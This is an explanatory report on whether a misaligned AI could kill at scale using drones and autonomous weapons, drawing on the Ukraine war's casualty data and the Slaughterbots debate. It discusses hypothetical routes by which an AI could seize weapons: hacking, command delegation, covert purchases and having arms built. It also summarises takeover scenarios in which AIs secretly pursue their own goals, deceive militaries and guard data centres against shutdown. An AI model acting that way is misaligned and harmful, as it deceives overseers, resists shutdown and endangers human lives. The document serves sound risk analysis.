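# Could a hostile AI kill at scale with drones, robots and autonomous weapons?

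## What are drones, military robots and autonomous weapons, and how could an AI come to control them?

In one proposed scenario for an AI catastrophe, a misaligned advanced AI takes over drones, military robots or autonomous weapons, is given command of them or has them built, and then uses them against people. A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, usually an aircraft, controlled by a remote person, software or both. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some drones are autonomous weapons, but a person chooses the targets for most of them. Autonomous weapons also include some that are not drones, such as the guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles.

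### What a misaligned AI is

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend and would reject. Such goals can arise because engineers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they reward something measurable that stands in for it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game, which gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to steer its boat in circles, hitting the same three targets again and again. The boat crashed into others, caught fire and never finished the race.

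An AI might seek weapons as an instrumental goal, meaning something worth having because it helps achieve another goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose task is to fetch coffee. It can't do so if someone switches it off, so staying switched on serves the task. Money, computing power and influence would likewise help with almost any ambitious goal. So would weapons, which can stop people from shutting an AI down or taking back its resources. The AI would not need to hate anyone, and threatening people might work as well as killing them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the incentive to seek power to be strongest in systems with ambitious goals and little supervision, though they call their premises plausible but not certain. They treat separately the case of a person who deliberately uses an AI to commit murder, because the dangerous goal is then the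 person's.

### The machines

An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small, cheap drone that a pilot flies through its own camera, often using it once, as a bomb. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as a platform that can serve as a bomb, a bomber, a scout or a radio relay, depending on what soldiers attach to it. It typically flies for minutes and reaches 10 or 20 kilometres. It needs a charged battery, a link to the pilot and somebody to launch it within range of the target. Ukraine also flies heavier bombers with several rotors, medium-range strike drones and interceptors that attack other drones, according to KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025).

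One-way attack drones look more like small aeroplanes. They fly to a target, often over hundreds of kilometres, and destroy themselves there. The best known is Iran's Shahed-136, which weighs about 200 kilograms. *Iran's Shahed-136 One-Way Attack Drone* (Reed, 2026) gives it a range of 1,000 to 2,500 kilometres at about 185 kilometres an hour, or five to thirteen hours in the air. Iran Watch, which tracks the country's weapons programmes, lists a smaller model that reaches 500 kilometres. *Networking the Shahed* (Hinz, 2026) explains that traditional drones of this class have no pilot watching through a camera. They fly automatically to targets that somebody programmed in beforehand, finding their way by motion sensors, satellite signals and, increasingly, cameras. This suits attacks on power stations and apartment blocks, but not on people who move about. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* traces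 the design's spread from Iran and the Houthi movement in Yemen to copies in Russia, the United States and China.

Large reusable drones carry missiles and return to base. The American Predator, which entered service in 1995, could stay in the air for about a day while its crew flew it by satellite link, sometimes from another continent. Such aircraft need runways, fuel, mechanics and people to reload them, so a hijacker without a ground crew could fly each one only once.

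Sea drones are uncrewed boats or submersibles. The explosive boats that Ukraine uses can travel several hundred kilometres under satellite control, but can hit only ships and targets on the coast. Ground robots move on wheels or tracks, usually work within a few kilometres of their operators, and depend on batteries, passable terrain and a radio link. In December 2024, Ukraine mounted an assault with robots and drones and no infantry, but CSIS notes that people were still driving the machines remotely.

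Humanoid robots have arms, legs and hands, and companies build them mainly for factories, warehouses and homes. They run for a few hours on a charge. They offer little as soldiers beyond what a cheap flying drone can do. They matter more as labour, because they could in principle load, repair and build other machines.

### From remote control to full autonomy

In the simplest case, a person flies the drone by radio for the whole flight, and an enemy can attack the link. Jamming drowns out the radio or satellite signals that the drone relies on. Spoofing sends it false signals that it accepts as real, which can make it mistake its own position, for example. A fibre-optic drone instead unspools a very thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries pictures and commands that cannot be jammed. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports cables as long as 50 kilometres.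 The cable also ties the drone to a control post on the ground.

Another answer to jamming is to shift work from the pilot to the machine. Software can keep a drone on course without satellite signals. In a machine-guided final approach, the pilot finds the target and marks it on the screen, and the drone then flies itself to the target even if the link drops. In early 2025, CSIS estimated that Ukrainian drones could recognise and lock on to a target from about one kilometre away in combat and two in good conditions. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, drones with this level of autonomy still generally need an operator to identify the target and people to retrain the software for unfamiliar surroundings.

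A weapon is fully autonomous when software chooses the target. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) define autonomous weapons in almost the same words. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile", so its user does not choose, or even know, which particular target it will hit, or exactly when and where.

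Governments have argued at the United Nations for a decade over how to define autonomous weapons. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from their expert group, the GGE on LAWS, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if a person set the parameters beforehand. In September 2026 the group's chair said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers meant it for. By the chair's reading, a weapon is autonomous if soldiers send it against a class of targets, such as any tank in a valley, and it picks among them. If they send it against one formation they have picked out, they have chosen the target themselves. The chair told the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted its report by consensus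 on 4 September. The conference produced no binding rules, but its 128 member countries agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years, after some objected to the word "negotiate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Russia has probably already used a fully autonomous drone in combat, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

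None of these definitions depends on how intelligent the weapon is. A missile that dives at any radar it detects may qualify as an autonomous weapon, even though it can't plan. A misaligned AI could also kill with drones that have no autonomy, by piloting them itself.

*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a November 2026 paper from the AI policy institute GovAI, describes a trade-off armies face in choosing where to run a drone's AI. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, need too much memory to fit on a drone today, so a drone that relies on one needs a link to outside computers, which an enemy can jam. Smaller models fit on board but do less. A hostile AI would face the same trade-off. It could fly its drones from a data centre and risk losing contact with them, or it could give them simpler software and lose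 much of the advantage of its own intelligence.

### Swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another. A hundred FPV drones flown by a hundred pilots are not a swarm, even if they all attack the same village. *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes several methods of control. The drones may follow flight paths planned in advance, as in drone light shows; a ground station or a lead drone may direct them all; or they may share information and decide among themselves what each will do. GAO counts all of these as swarm control, though the drones in a light show need not coordinate with one another once they are in the air.

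Real coordination lets one person direct many drones and lets the group carry on after losing some of them. Ukrainian units already use small swarms. "You set the target and they do the rest," said an officer quoted in *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones*. The drones decide which of them attacks first and when.

Drones that coordinate with each other need fewer pilots, but this would matter less to an AI than to an army. An AI with enough computing power could run thousands of copies of itself and assign one to each drone, provided the copies reacted quickly enough and stayed connected to the drones. Local coordination would be more useful to an AI because not every drone would need a working connection to a distant controller.

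### How an AI could gain control

An AI could gain control of armed machines in five broad ways. It could take over existing weapons, be given command of them, convert civilian machines, acquire weapons in secret, or have weapons built. It could also combine these methods, which differ mainly in how much the AI needs from people and how long people have to notice.

An AI could take over existing weapons by breaking into the computers that run them or the communication links used to steer them. It would not need a factory, but it could use only weapons that were fuelled, armed and reachable over a network. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a slower route, in which an AI helps an ally develop technology and builds in a hidden way to control it.

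An AI could be given command of weapons without having to hack them. Armed forces increasingly rely on command software, which gathers battlefield data, proposes or assigns targets and passes orders to weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that as software speeds up fighting, commanders will hand it more and more decisions to keep pace, even if they would prefer a world in which nobody did. In their hypothetical example, a leader who expects a 99 per cent chance of losing a war without such systems may accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them. In one of their scenarios, AIs behave as intended for years or decades and start to act differently only after people have ceded much of their power. An AI in that position would have mechanics, fuel and obedient soldiers as well as the weapons.

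Civilian machines include delivery drones, self-driving cars and household robots. Many of them take instructions or software updates over a network, which an intruder could try to exploit. Civilian machines can be easy to put to military use. Ukrainian forces, for example, fly the DJI Mavic, a Chinese consumer camera drone. But unless somebody arms such a machine, it can do harm only through its weight and speed.

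An AI acquiring weapons in secret would need money and helpers. Hendrycks and colleagues think a rogue AI could steal funds through cyberattacks and hire people for physical work or as armed guards. These people might not know whom they were working for. The need for secrecy would probably limit the size of the arsenal, because each additional purchase, storeroom and employee increases the chance of discovery.

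An AI could have weapons built openly, in the factories of a government or company that believes the weapons are its own. For instance, it might offer advanced arms to a country that lags behind its rivals, in return for protection and resources. The most far-reaching version assumes an industrial explosion, a hypothesised rapid growth in physical production once robots can build more robots. Building weapons takes longer than hijacking them, but the AI would not be limited to those that already exist.

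### Scales of harm

"Killing at scale" can mean killing people in a crowded square or across a continent, and an argument that holds for the first may fail for the second. This report therefore separates claims into four levels, with rough boundaries between them.

| Scale | What happens | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Massacre | One attack, or a short series, in one place | Dozens to thousands |
| City | A large part of a city's people die | Tens of thousands to millions |
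| Country | A large part of a country's people die, or its state collapses | Millions to hundreds of millions |
| Civilizational scale | Much of humanity dies, or organised society breaks down worldwide | Up to billions |

Killing half of humanity, about four billion people, would mean killing four million times as many people as a massacre of a thousand. Larger attacks are also difficult in a different way. A massacre can succeed through surprise alone, but a campaign against a country has to continue for weeks or months after the surprise is over, while people hide, shoot back and cut off the attacker's electricity.

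Civilizational scale differs from existential catastrophe, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. Their definition includes both extinction and a permanent dystopia. If an AI used armed drones to keep a frightened population under permanent control, the result would meet their definition even if the AI killed far fewer people than the last row of the table lists.

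## Why do some people think a hostile AI could kill at scale with drones, and why do others doubt it?

People worried about mass killing by drone before many of them worried that an AI might be the killer. Most of the public argument has been about terrorists and rogue states, and it needs some adapting before it applies to a misaligned AI. In its AI version, the case for the danger rests on five premises:

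1. Lethal machines are cheap enough to make or obtain in very large numbers.
2. Software can direct them, without a pilot for each one.
3. An AI could gain control of them.
4. Defences would fail to stop enough of them.
5. With enough drones, an attacker could kill a large part of a population.

Each premise has to hold more firmly as the scale of the killing grows. Defences need to fail in only one place for a massacre, but they would have to fail on most continents for killing at civilizational scale.

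The claim with the most evidence behind it is that drones are cheap. In *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers about drones as weapons of mass destruction, Choussat (2026) puts the price of a small armed drone at $500 and attributes 80 per cent of casualties in the war in Ukraine to drone strikes. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, expects production of cheap drones to speed up further. However, a kill can cost much more than the price of one drone. Choussat also writes that 75 per cent of some types never reach their targets, so an attacker using those types pays for about four drones for each one that arrives.

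Software already flies some drones through the last stretch of an attack, but people still find the targets for most of them. Some think this is because software can't do it, in which case an AI that relied on the same software would hit the same limit. Others think armies use people to avoid killing their own soldiers, and an attacker who didn't care about that could use software to find the targets.

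The older debate is little help in judging whether an AI could gain control, because its participants assumed that people would own and launch the weapons. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the think tank CNAS, told the Council on Foreign Relations that robots would not be building other robots and launching them on their own any time soon, and that a human is always involved at some level. But a human is a safeguard only if they know what the AI is doing and can stop it. The evidence on whether an AI could gain control concerns how secure military networks are, how much authority armies give to command software, and how quickly robots could take over factory work.

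Evidence from the war in Ukraine supports both sides on whether defences could stop such an attack. Jammers, nets and interceptors stop a great many drones, but jamming doesn't work against drones steered through fibre-optic cable.

The argument that large numbers of drones would be enough to kill at scale usually starts with how few people are needed to operate them. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a web page that warns against such weapons, points out that an army with twice as many guns also needs twice as many soldiers to fire them, whereas one person could activate a swarm of any size. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that armed, fully autonomous swarms could exceed any threshold for mass casualties. Both arguments address the need for operators but not other limits, such as factories, batteries, launch sites and people's ability to hide.

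Campaigners for a ban have estimated what such an attack would cost. They assumed that a very small killer drone would cost $100 in mass production, that delivery would double the cost, and that half of the drones would kill someone. That comes to $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. The success rate is a guess about machines that nobody had built, and it is at least twice the rate that Choussat reports for some real drones. The estimate also keeps the cost per death constant, although survivors would go indoors and soldiers would shoot back as the attack went on. The researcher Alexey Turchin has tried to extend this kind of estimate to all of humanity.

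### The exchange over *Slaughterbots*

The best-known version of the argument is *Slaughterbots*, a short film released in November 2017 by Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. In the film, an executive presents palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill with a small explosive, and says $25 million could buy enough of them to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder politicians and student activists. Campaigners showed the film at a United Nations meeting in Geneva that November, and it had more than two million views by Christmas.

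Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, responded in December with *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He accepted that the technology to build the drones existed, but called the film "very much science fiction". He disputed four of its assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes in full. The film assumes that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". He wrote that chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film, but conceded that nothing could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons.

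In January 2018, Russell, Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn published a point-by-point rebuttal to Scharre, *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*. They still thought it plausible that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, because an attacker can launch more of them without recruiting more people. They said Scharre's doubt that a treaty would help was inconsistent with the historical record, and they thought it wishful to expect an unregulated arms race to make anyone safer.

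Scharre (2018) ended the exchange with *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, in which he cited two recent attacks by armed groups, one with 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and one with three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged tanker. He expected larger and more autonomous attacks like these, eventually with drones that cooperate, but he did not expect such groups to reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction. By then the two sides agreed about what engineers could build. Scharre wrote that their disagreement had as much to do with politics and how institutions respond to a new technology as with the technology itself.

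A year later both men spoke to a reporter for Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019). Russell said colleagues who work on drones could build an assassin drone as a class project, and the real barrier was mass production. No spy agency could find everyone who makes a few such drones, but inspectors might detect a factory mass-producing them. He therefore wanted a treaty with an inspection system, perhaps like the one for chemical weapons. Scharre answered that a growing threat also gives people more reason to invest in countermeasures. Defenders may well catch up, as he expects, but the first large attack could come before they do. *Breaking Defense* suggested that such an attack might work only once, as the hijackings of 11 September 2001 did.

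Some of what Scharre doubted has since happened. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022), a Turkish arms company advertised its Kargu drones as capable of "autonomous hit" and face recognition, and the United Nations found that they had reached non-state groups and been used in Libya in 2020 despite an arms embargo. Governments now mass-produce small armed drones, but most of these are larger machines with human pilots, and armies bought them to fight other armies.

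The drone in the film has been slower to appear. A reader commenting on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* noted that three years after the film nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones, and inferred that they were neither that easy to make nor that useful. The inference is weaker now but still has some force. Choussat argued in 2026 that the necessary technology mostly exists, citing fist-sized scouting drones and a larger Russian weapon, the V2U, that can track people. Choussat calls the remaining barrier "integration", meaning the work of fitting these abilities into one small and efficient machine, which engineers often find is the hard part.

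Two of Scharre's four assumptions may be easier to meet if the attacker is a misaligned AI. Whether governments can keep weapons away from terrorists hardly matters if the AI already works inside the army that owns them. Software might also be good at coordinating a large attack, which Scharre thought was beyond terrorists. But somebody would still have to mass-produce the drones, and the defences would still have to fail. An AI has no obvious advantage with either unless it can also run factories or interfere with the defenders' systems. *Breaking Defense* advised its readers to fear robots that obey the wrong human rather than robots that rebel, but a drone that follows orders would also obey a misaligned AI in command.

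### Does indiscriminate killing need less intelligence?

Choussat's essay reopened the question in July 2026 with a different argument. Choussat researches military technology at the Center for AI Safety, and Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, advised on the essay's premise. The essay is again about human attackers, chiefly rogue states and the groups they sponsor.

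Choussat argues that armies still use pilots, even though software can fly a drone and recognise a person, because battlefields are full of things meant to fool or destroy the drone. It has to tell a camouflaged friend from an enemy, ignore decoys, anticipate defences and find the weak point of an armoured vehicle. Several drones may have to divide these tasks among themselves. People are still better at these tasks. An attacker who wants to kill unprotected civilians at random can skip nearly all of them, because the drone only has to detect a person and reach them. Choussat cites a remark from the Azov brigade, a Ukrainian unit, that a force indifferent to civilian deaths can just strike whatever is moving.

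If this is right, the slow progress of autonomy in Ukraine is a poor guide to the danger, since armies there are attempting the harder task. Choussat adds that since 2022 drones have been able to map the inside of buildings and find people there, for example to locate hostages. These drones typically cost tens of thousands of dollars, partly because they have to return or transmit what they find. Choussat thinks a disposable version would cost thousands, either now or within a few years.

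The claim that an indiscriminate drone needs less judgement is persuasive, since telling a person from a wall is much easier than telling a soldier from a prisoner. But a mission depends on more than that judgement. The drone must still reach people, and Choussat names energy as the main constraint on very small drones. Drones that attack whatever moves would also be wasted on dogs, traffic and other drones. The estimated price of a disposable version is extrapolated from separate demonstrations, not from a working weapon.

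Readers who commented on the essay raised several objections, including that cheaper ways to kill exist. A terrorist who wants to kill strangers can drive a truck into a crowd or open fire on it, and a state that wants to destroy a city has had bombers since the Second World War. Choussat replied that drones would let an attacker threaten far more people with a small load, which might appeal to a weak state as a deterrent even if a terrorist had no use for it.

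Others doubted that anyone could develop the weapon unnoticed. They argued that it would need repeated outdoor trials, and that terrorist groups have few first-rate engineers and are constantly watched. One commenter thought that even Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, could not hide such a programme from Israeli intelligence. Choussat accepted that terrorists would not be the first to develop the weapon, but argued that once large armies had made autonomous drones a standard product, smaller groups could obtain them as they now obtain guns. Iran's Shahed drones reached the Houthis in Yemen in a similar way.

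Another objection was that countries watch their borders. A shipment of drones big enough to threaten a city is harder to hide than a handful, and a government that intercepted one would tighten its checks and might bomb the senders. An attacker who has lost a shipment worth millions of dollars can't simply keep trying. Some commenters expected a determined group to get through anyway, but others answered that the security services have a good record of stopping domestic plots, especially complicated ones involving many people.

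These objections do not apply equally to a misaligned AI. Trucks and rifles suit a terrorist group because it has members willing to use them. An AI would start without such followers, so machines that follow orders would be more useful to it than to a terrorist group. The need to test weapons in secret and get them across guarded borders would seriously hinder an AI that tried to assemble an arsenal in hiding. It would hardly hinder one that took over an army's drones, because the army would have tested them openly and stored them inside the country.

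The commenters object that armies nearly always want to kill combatants and spare the people around them, so they have little reason to order indiscriminate drones. Choussat agrees that this is why countries capable of mass-producing such drones haven't done so. A misaligned AI would therefore probably inherit weapons designed to be used selectively and to require a human pilot or human approval, and would have to work around those features.

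### What drones do in takeover scenarios

In stories about AI takeover, drones do at least three jobs. They may be the main weapon, as in *Slaughterbots*, they may hunt for survivors after another attack has killed most people, or they may guard the data centres, power plants and factories the AI depends on.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the most widely discussed scenario, gives them the second job. In it, a leading American company's AI, Agent-5, is secretly working for itself. In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is using its own AI to develop terrifying drones, robots and missiles, and offers to supply better ones. The generals agree to take humans out of the loop despite their discomfort. Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing. By the end of 2028, AI-run industrial zones are producing a million robots a month, and by 2029 both countries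 have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before anyone sees them.

The two countries then agree to replace their AIs with a shared successor, which turns out to serve the AIs' interests rather than the countries'. In mid-2030 the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Drones attack people only afterwards, when they target the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors in submarines. The AI in this story therefore uses biological weapons for most of the killing, even though it has drones far better than any that exist now and a rapidly expanding industrial base.

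*AI 2027* is a scenario that stresses how uncertain its later years are and includes a second ending in which humans slow down and keep control. It shows what several informed people found plausible, which is weaker evidence than a test or a war. Still, they could have had drones do all the killing and chose not to.

The drones' task in that ending is easier in some ways than a direct attack on humanity, because few targets remain, no army is defending them, and the AI can take its time. It is harder in other ways, because the survivors are the people who were best hidden to start with, and a drone that can find a person in a street may be useless against a submarine. The drones mainly make the difference between killing most people and killing everyone. *AI 2027* doesn't help answer whether drones could cause a catastrophe on their own, because in that ending they hunt survivors after the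 catastrophe has already happened.

Guarding the AI takes the fewest machines. Near the end of 2027 in the same story, Agent-5 holds back from an open coup partly because people could still "pull the plug". Two years later, everyone assumes the AIs would beat humans in a fight and hardly anyone considers resisting, so the weapons protect the AI before it fires them at anybody.

Another 2025 scenario shows why an AI might want such protection. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) describes an AI called U3 that hides its goals by acting cooperative and secretly takes control of its makers' infrastructure. Clymer, an AI safety researcher, presents the story as a worst nightmare, not a prediction. If people discovered such a takeover, they could cut the electricity or bomb the buildings. Armed drones guarding a data centre would have short distances to fly and chargers nearby,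 and they wouldn't have to search for attackers. They could stop a crowd or a team of engineers, and might make a takeover permanent while killing comparatively few people. They would be much less effective against missiles, or against someone who cut a power line a hundred kilometres away.

### Would a capable AI choose drones?

A common objection to the drone route, reflected in *AI 2027*, is that an AI clever enough to take over the world would have better ways to kill. A contagious disease multiplies as it spreads, whereas somebody has to build, charge and launch every drone. A drone attack is also immediately visible, and its victims can shoot back. One commenter on Choussat's essay similarly argued that human attackers who wanted to kill everyone in an area would be more likely to use gas, disease or an ordinary siege.

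Some writers doubt that the alternatives to drones are so dependable. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) calls the biological attack in that scenario "far from the slam-dunk" it appears to be, and objects that only one side in the story benefits from superhuman AI. If defenders had comparable tools, they might weaken the attack. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't make drones a better option, because defenders could also use AI to detect and shoot them down.

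A better reason to prefer drones is that they are easier to control. Choussat argues that a state would find them more useful than biological weapons, which act slowly and also threaten their owner, or chemical weapons, which are hard to spread across a whole city. A swarm could besiege one city and leave the next alone. An epidemic could destroy even an AI if it still needed people to run its power stations and repair its machines. Drones would let it kill the people who resisted and frighten the rest into working. This suggests that such an AI would use drones to coerce people, killing perhaps thousands or millions, rather than to exterminate them.

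The other reply is that an AI could be dangerous without being so capable. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that narrower abilities, available sooner, could be as dangerous as some that only a superintelligent AI would have. An AI with these narrower abilities might be unable to design a new weapon and have to use existing ones, and there are already very large numbers of armed drones. It might also act early and clumsily if it expected its makers to shut it down or replace it.

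One problem with this reply is that the less capable an AI is, the more it needs weapons that other people have already built, and the worse it is likely to be at getting hold of them and keeping them supplied against resistance. An AI that could solve those problems alone could probably also find another way to kill. Drones are most plausible as a route for an AI between these extremes, one too limited to invent something worse but trusted enough that an army has already put it in charge of its drones.

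## What have drones done in recent wars?

The war in Ukraine offers the best evidence of how many people drones can kill. When Russia began its full-scale invasion in 2022, artillery caused about 80 per cent of casualties, according to *Russia now loses more soldiers than it recruits*, Euromaidan Press' analysis of four years of daily reports from Ukraine's General Staff. First-person-view (FPV) drones now cause more casualties than artillery. Nearly all the detailed figures come from Ukraine, which has reasons to publish impressive numbers, so their reliability depends on who counted and how.

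### The share of casualties

Drones are usually estimated to cause 70 to 80 per cent of casualties (dead and wounded) in the Ukraine war. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, gave that range for Russian casualties. In January 2026, a Latvian intelligence service gave the same range for both sides, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). NV's *Brovdi touts 'Standard 10' to boost Russian losses via drone crews* reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said in March 2026 that drones caused 90 per cent of Russian losses at the front.

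These estimates are less independent than they look. Gigafact (2026), a fact-checking service, found that the 70 per cent figure common in spring 2025 came mainly from statements by Ukrainian officials that weren't backed by verified data. The Latvians may have their own sources, but if the institutes all got the number from Ukrainian officials, their agreement is little evidence that it is correct. Drones' share of strikes is also easy to confuse with their share of casualties. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026) says that drones carry out about 90 per cent of strikes on enemy targets, but many of those targets are vehicles and equipment.

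A medical facility near the city of Pokrovsk attributed 70 per cent of the injuries it recorded among Ukrainian soldiers and civilians to FPV drone attacks along roads, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction*. That figure comes from one facility on one part of the front, and people who died on the spot would not have reached it. Gigafact reports that United Nations monitors attributed 34 per cent of the civilian casualties they verified in April 2026 to short-range drones and another 43 per cent to long-range missiles and drones combined.

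Ukraine's own totals allow a rough check of the share of Russian casualties caused by drones. *Ukrainian drones increased Russian military losses in July* (Levytska, 2026) cites defence ministry figures showing that drones killed or seriously wounded about 30,270 Russian soldiers in July 2026. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 1, 2026* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026) gives the General Staff's total for all Russian casualties that month as 42,860. Drones' share would then be 71 per cent, which fits the usual estimate. But the same calculation for February gives slightly more than 100 per cent, because the ministry credits drones with about 26,200 casualties and the General Staff counted only 26,090 from all causes. At least one of the two series must be wrong, or they count different things. It is safe to say that drones cause most of the casualties, but nobody has measured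 the share precisely.

### Ukraine's count of recorded hits

Ukrainian crews record their strikes in DELTA, the army's battlefield software, and specialists at Brave1, a government defence technology programme, check the recordings. By 19 November 2026 they had counted more than two million targets hit that year, according to h.ua's *Безпілотники України уразили понад 2 млн цілей у 2026 році* (2026). The total for all of 2025 was nearly 820,000, according to Briefly's *Drones carried out over 80% of all Ukrainian battlefield hits against Russia*. The count for October 2026 was more than 257,000, about two and a half times as many as in January.

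The two million hits include more than 320,000 soldiers killed or seriously wounded, so about one hit in six was on a person. The other targets included vehicles, air defences, jammers, command posts, warehouses and other drones.

The count could be too high or too low. Units earn points for every verified strike and exchange them for more drones, robots and jamming equipment, which gives them a reason to film everything but also to claim doubtful hits. If several crews hit the same target, it may be counted more than once. On the other hand, Ukraine does not count soldiers in a dugout if the video shows no bodies, according to Kabachynskyi in *Ukraine's Drones Destroy 30,000 Russian Soldiers in January Alone*. Requiring video makes it harder to invent strikes, but the people who check the videos work for the government that publishes the results.

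It is even less clear how many of these soldiers died. On 8 November 2026 Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the military's drone branch, reported hitting 801 soldiers, of whom 281 (35 per cent) died and 520 were wounded, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Unmanned Systems Forces Set New Record, Hitting 801 Russian Troops* (2026). The analysis in Euromaidan Press estimates two deaths for every wounded survivor in 2026, across all weapons. Applying these proportions to the 320,000 gives between 110,000 and 215,000 deaths in less than eleven months. Either number would count as killing on the scale of a city, but the deaths were spread along a front more than a thousand kilometres long, mostly among soldiers whose commanders had sent them there.

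### Hit rates and drones per casualty

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of how often FPV drones hit their targets. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian drone team and kept his own statistics. He reports that 43 per cent of sorties hit the intended target and detonated. The rate falls to between 20 and 30 per cent if it includes missions commanders requested but the team declined because of weather, technical faults or jamming.

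Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of the team's sorties. In about 10 per cent, the drone reached its target but the warhead failed to explode. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them from taking off. The successes were also less impressive because most of the sorties went after targets that another weapon, usually a mortar or a reusable drone, had already hit. Jajcay could not remember one strike on a target beyond the range of mortars.

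This was one team on one part of the front, and the technology has improved since. A think-tank report covered by Breaking Defense (2025) found that AI guidance raised the chance of a hit three- or four-fold. Such a gain is only possible for crews that start well below Jajcay's rate of 43 per cent, since tripling that would exceed 100 per cent.

Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces flew 435,700 strike missions between September and November 2026 and reported hitting 188,145 targets, according to h.ua's *СБС виконали 710 тисяч бойових місій за три місяці* (2026). That is 43 targets per 100 flights. Jajcay's much smaller dataset gives the same rate, but the match is partly luck because the Unmanned Systems Forces' flights include reusable drones that can hit several targets on one trip. Over 100 days in the summer of 2025, the same force hit 39 targets per 100 flights, based on figures in Gwara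 Media's *Joint Unmanned Systems Forces group destroyed or damaged over 75,000 Russian targets*. If these counts are right, Ukraine's drone campaign grew mostly because it flew more missions, and the number of targets hit per flight rose only slightly.

A drone can hit its target without hitting a person. Nobody publishes the number of drones used per casualty, but four sets of Ukrainian figures allow an estimate. One set covers January 2026, when the Unmanned Systems Forces used up 37,054 FPV drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drones flew three sorties per minute in January*.

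| Period and force | Drones or flights | Russian casualties | Per casualty | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025, Unmanned Systems Forces | 197,710 strike flights | 18,501 | 10.7 | Gwara Media |
| January 2026, Unmanned Systems Forces | 37,054 FPV drones used up | 9,381 | 4 | Euromaidan Press |
| June 2026, all Ukrainian forces | About 450,000 FPV drones launched | About 27,000 | 17 | Euromaidan Press, Levytska |
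| September to November 2026, Unmanned Systems Forces | 435,700 strike flights | 50,289 | 8.7 | h.ua |

The January figure is too low, because heavier bombers and camera drones that drop grenades caused some of those casualties. The June figure is rougher than the others because it rests on a count of 301,000 Russian FPV drones launched that month and a statement that Ukraine launches 50% more. It also includes every drone that Ukraine aimed at a truck or an antenna. Overall, Ukraine uses roughly 4 to 17 drones or flights for each soldier it kills or seriously wounds, and ten is a reasonable middle estimate. Since between a third and two thirds of these soldiers die, Ukraine uses roughly 6 to 50 for each soldier it kills.

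Robert Brovdi, who commands the Unmanned Systems Forces, put the average cost of hitting one soldier in autumn 2026 at $1,050, with the monthly figure falling from $1,212 in September to $859 in November. At the $500 per sortie that Jajcay gives, $1,050 would pay for about two FPV drone flights, far fewer than the 8.7 in the table. Either many of the flights used drones that came back, or Brovdi's force counted only the flights aimed at people. His figure implies a cost of $1,600 to $3,000 per death. That is four to seven times the $400 that campaigners for a ban assumed, but still very low for a weapon of war.

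### How far the danger reaches

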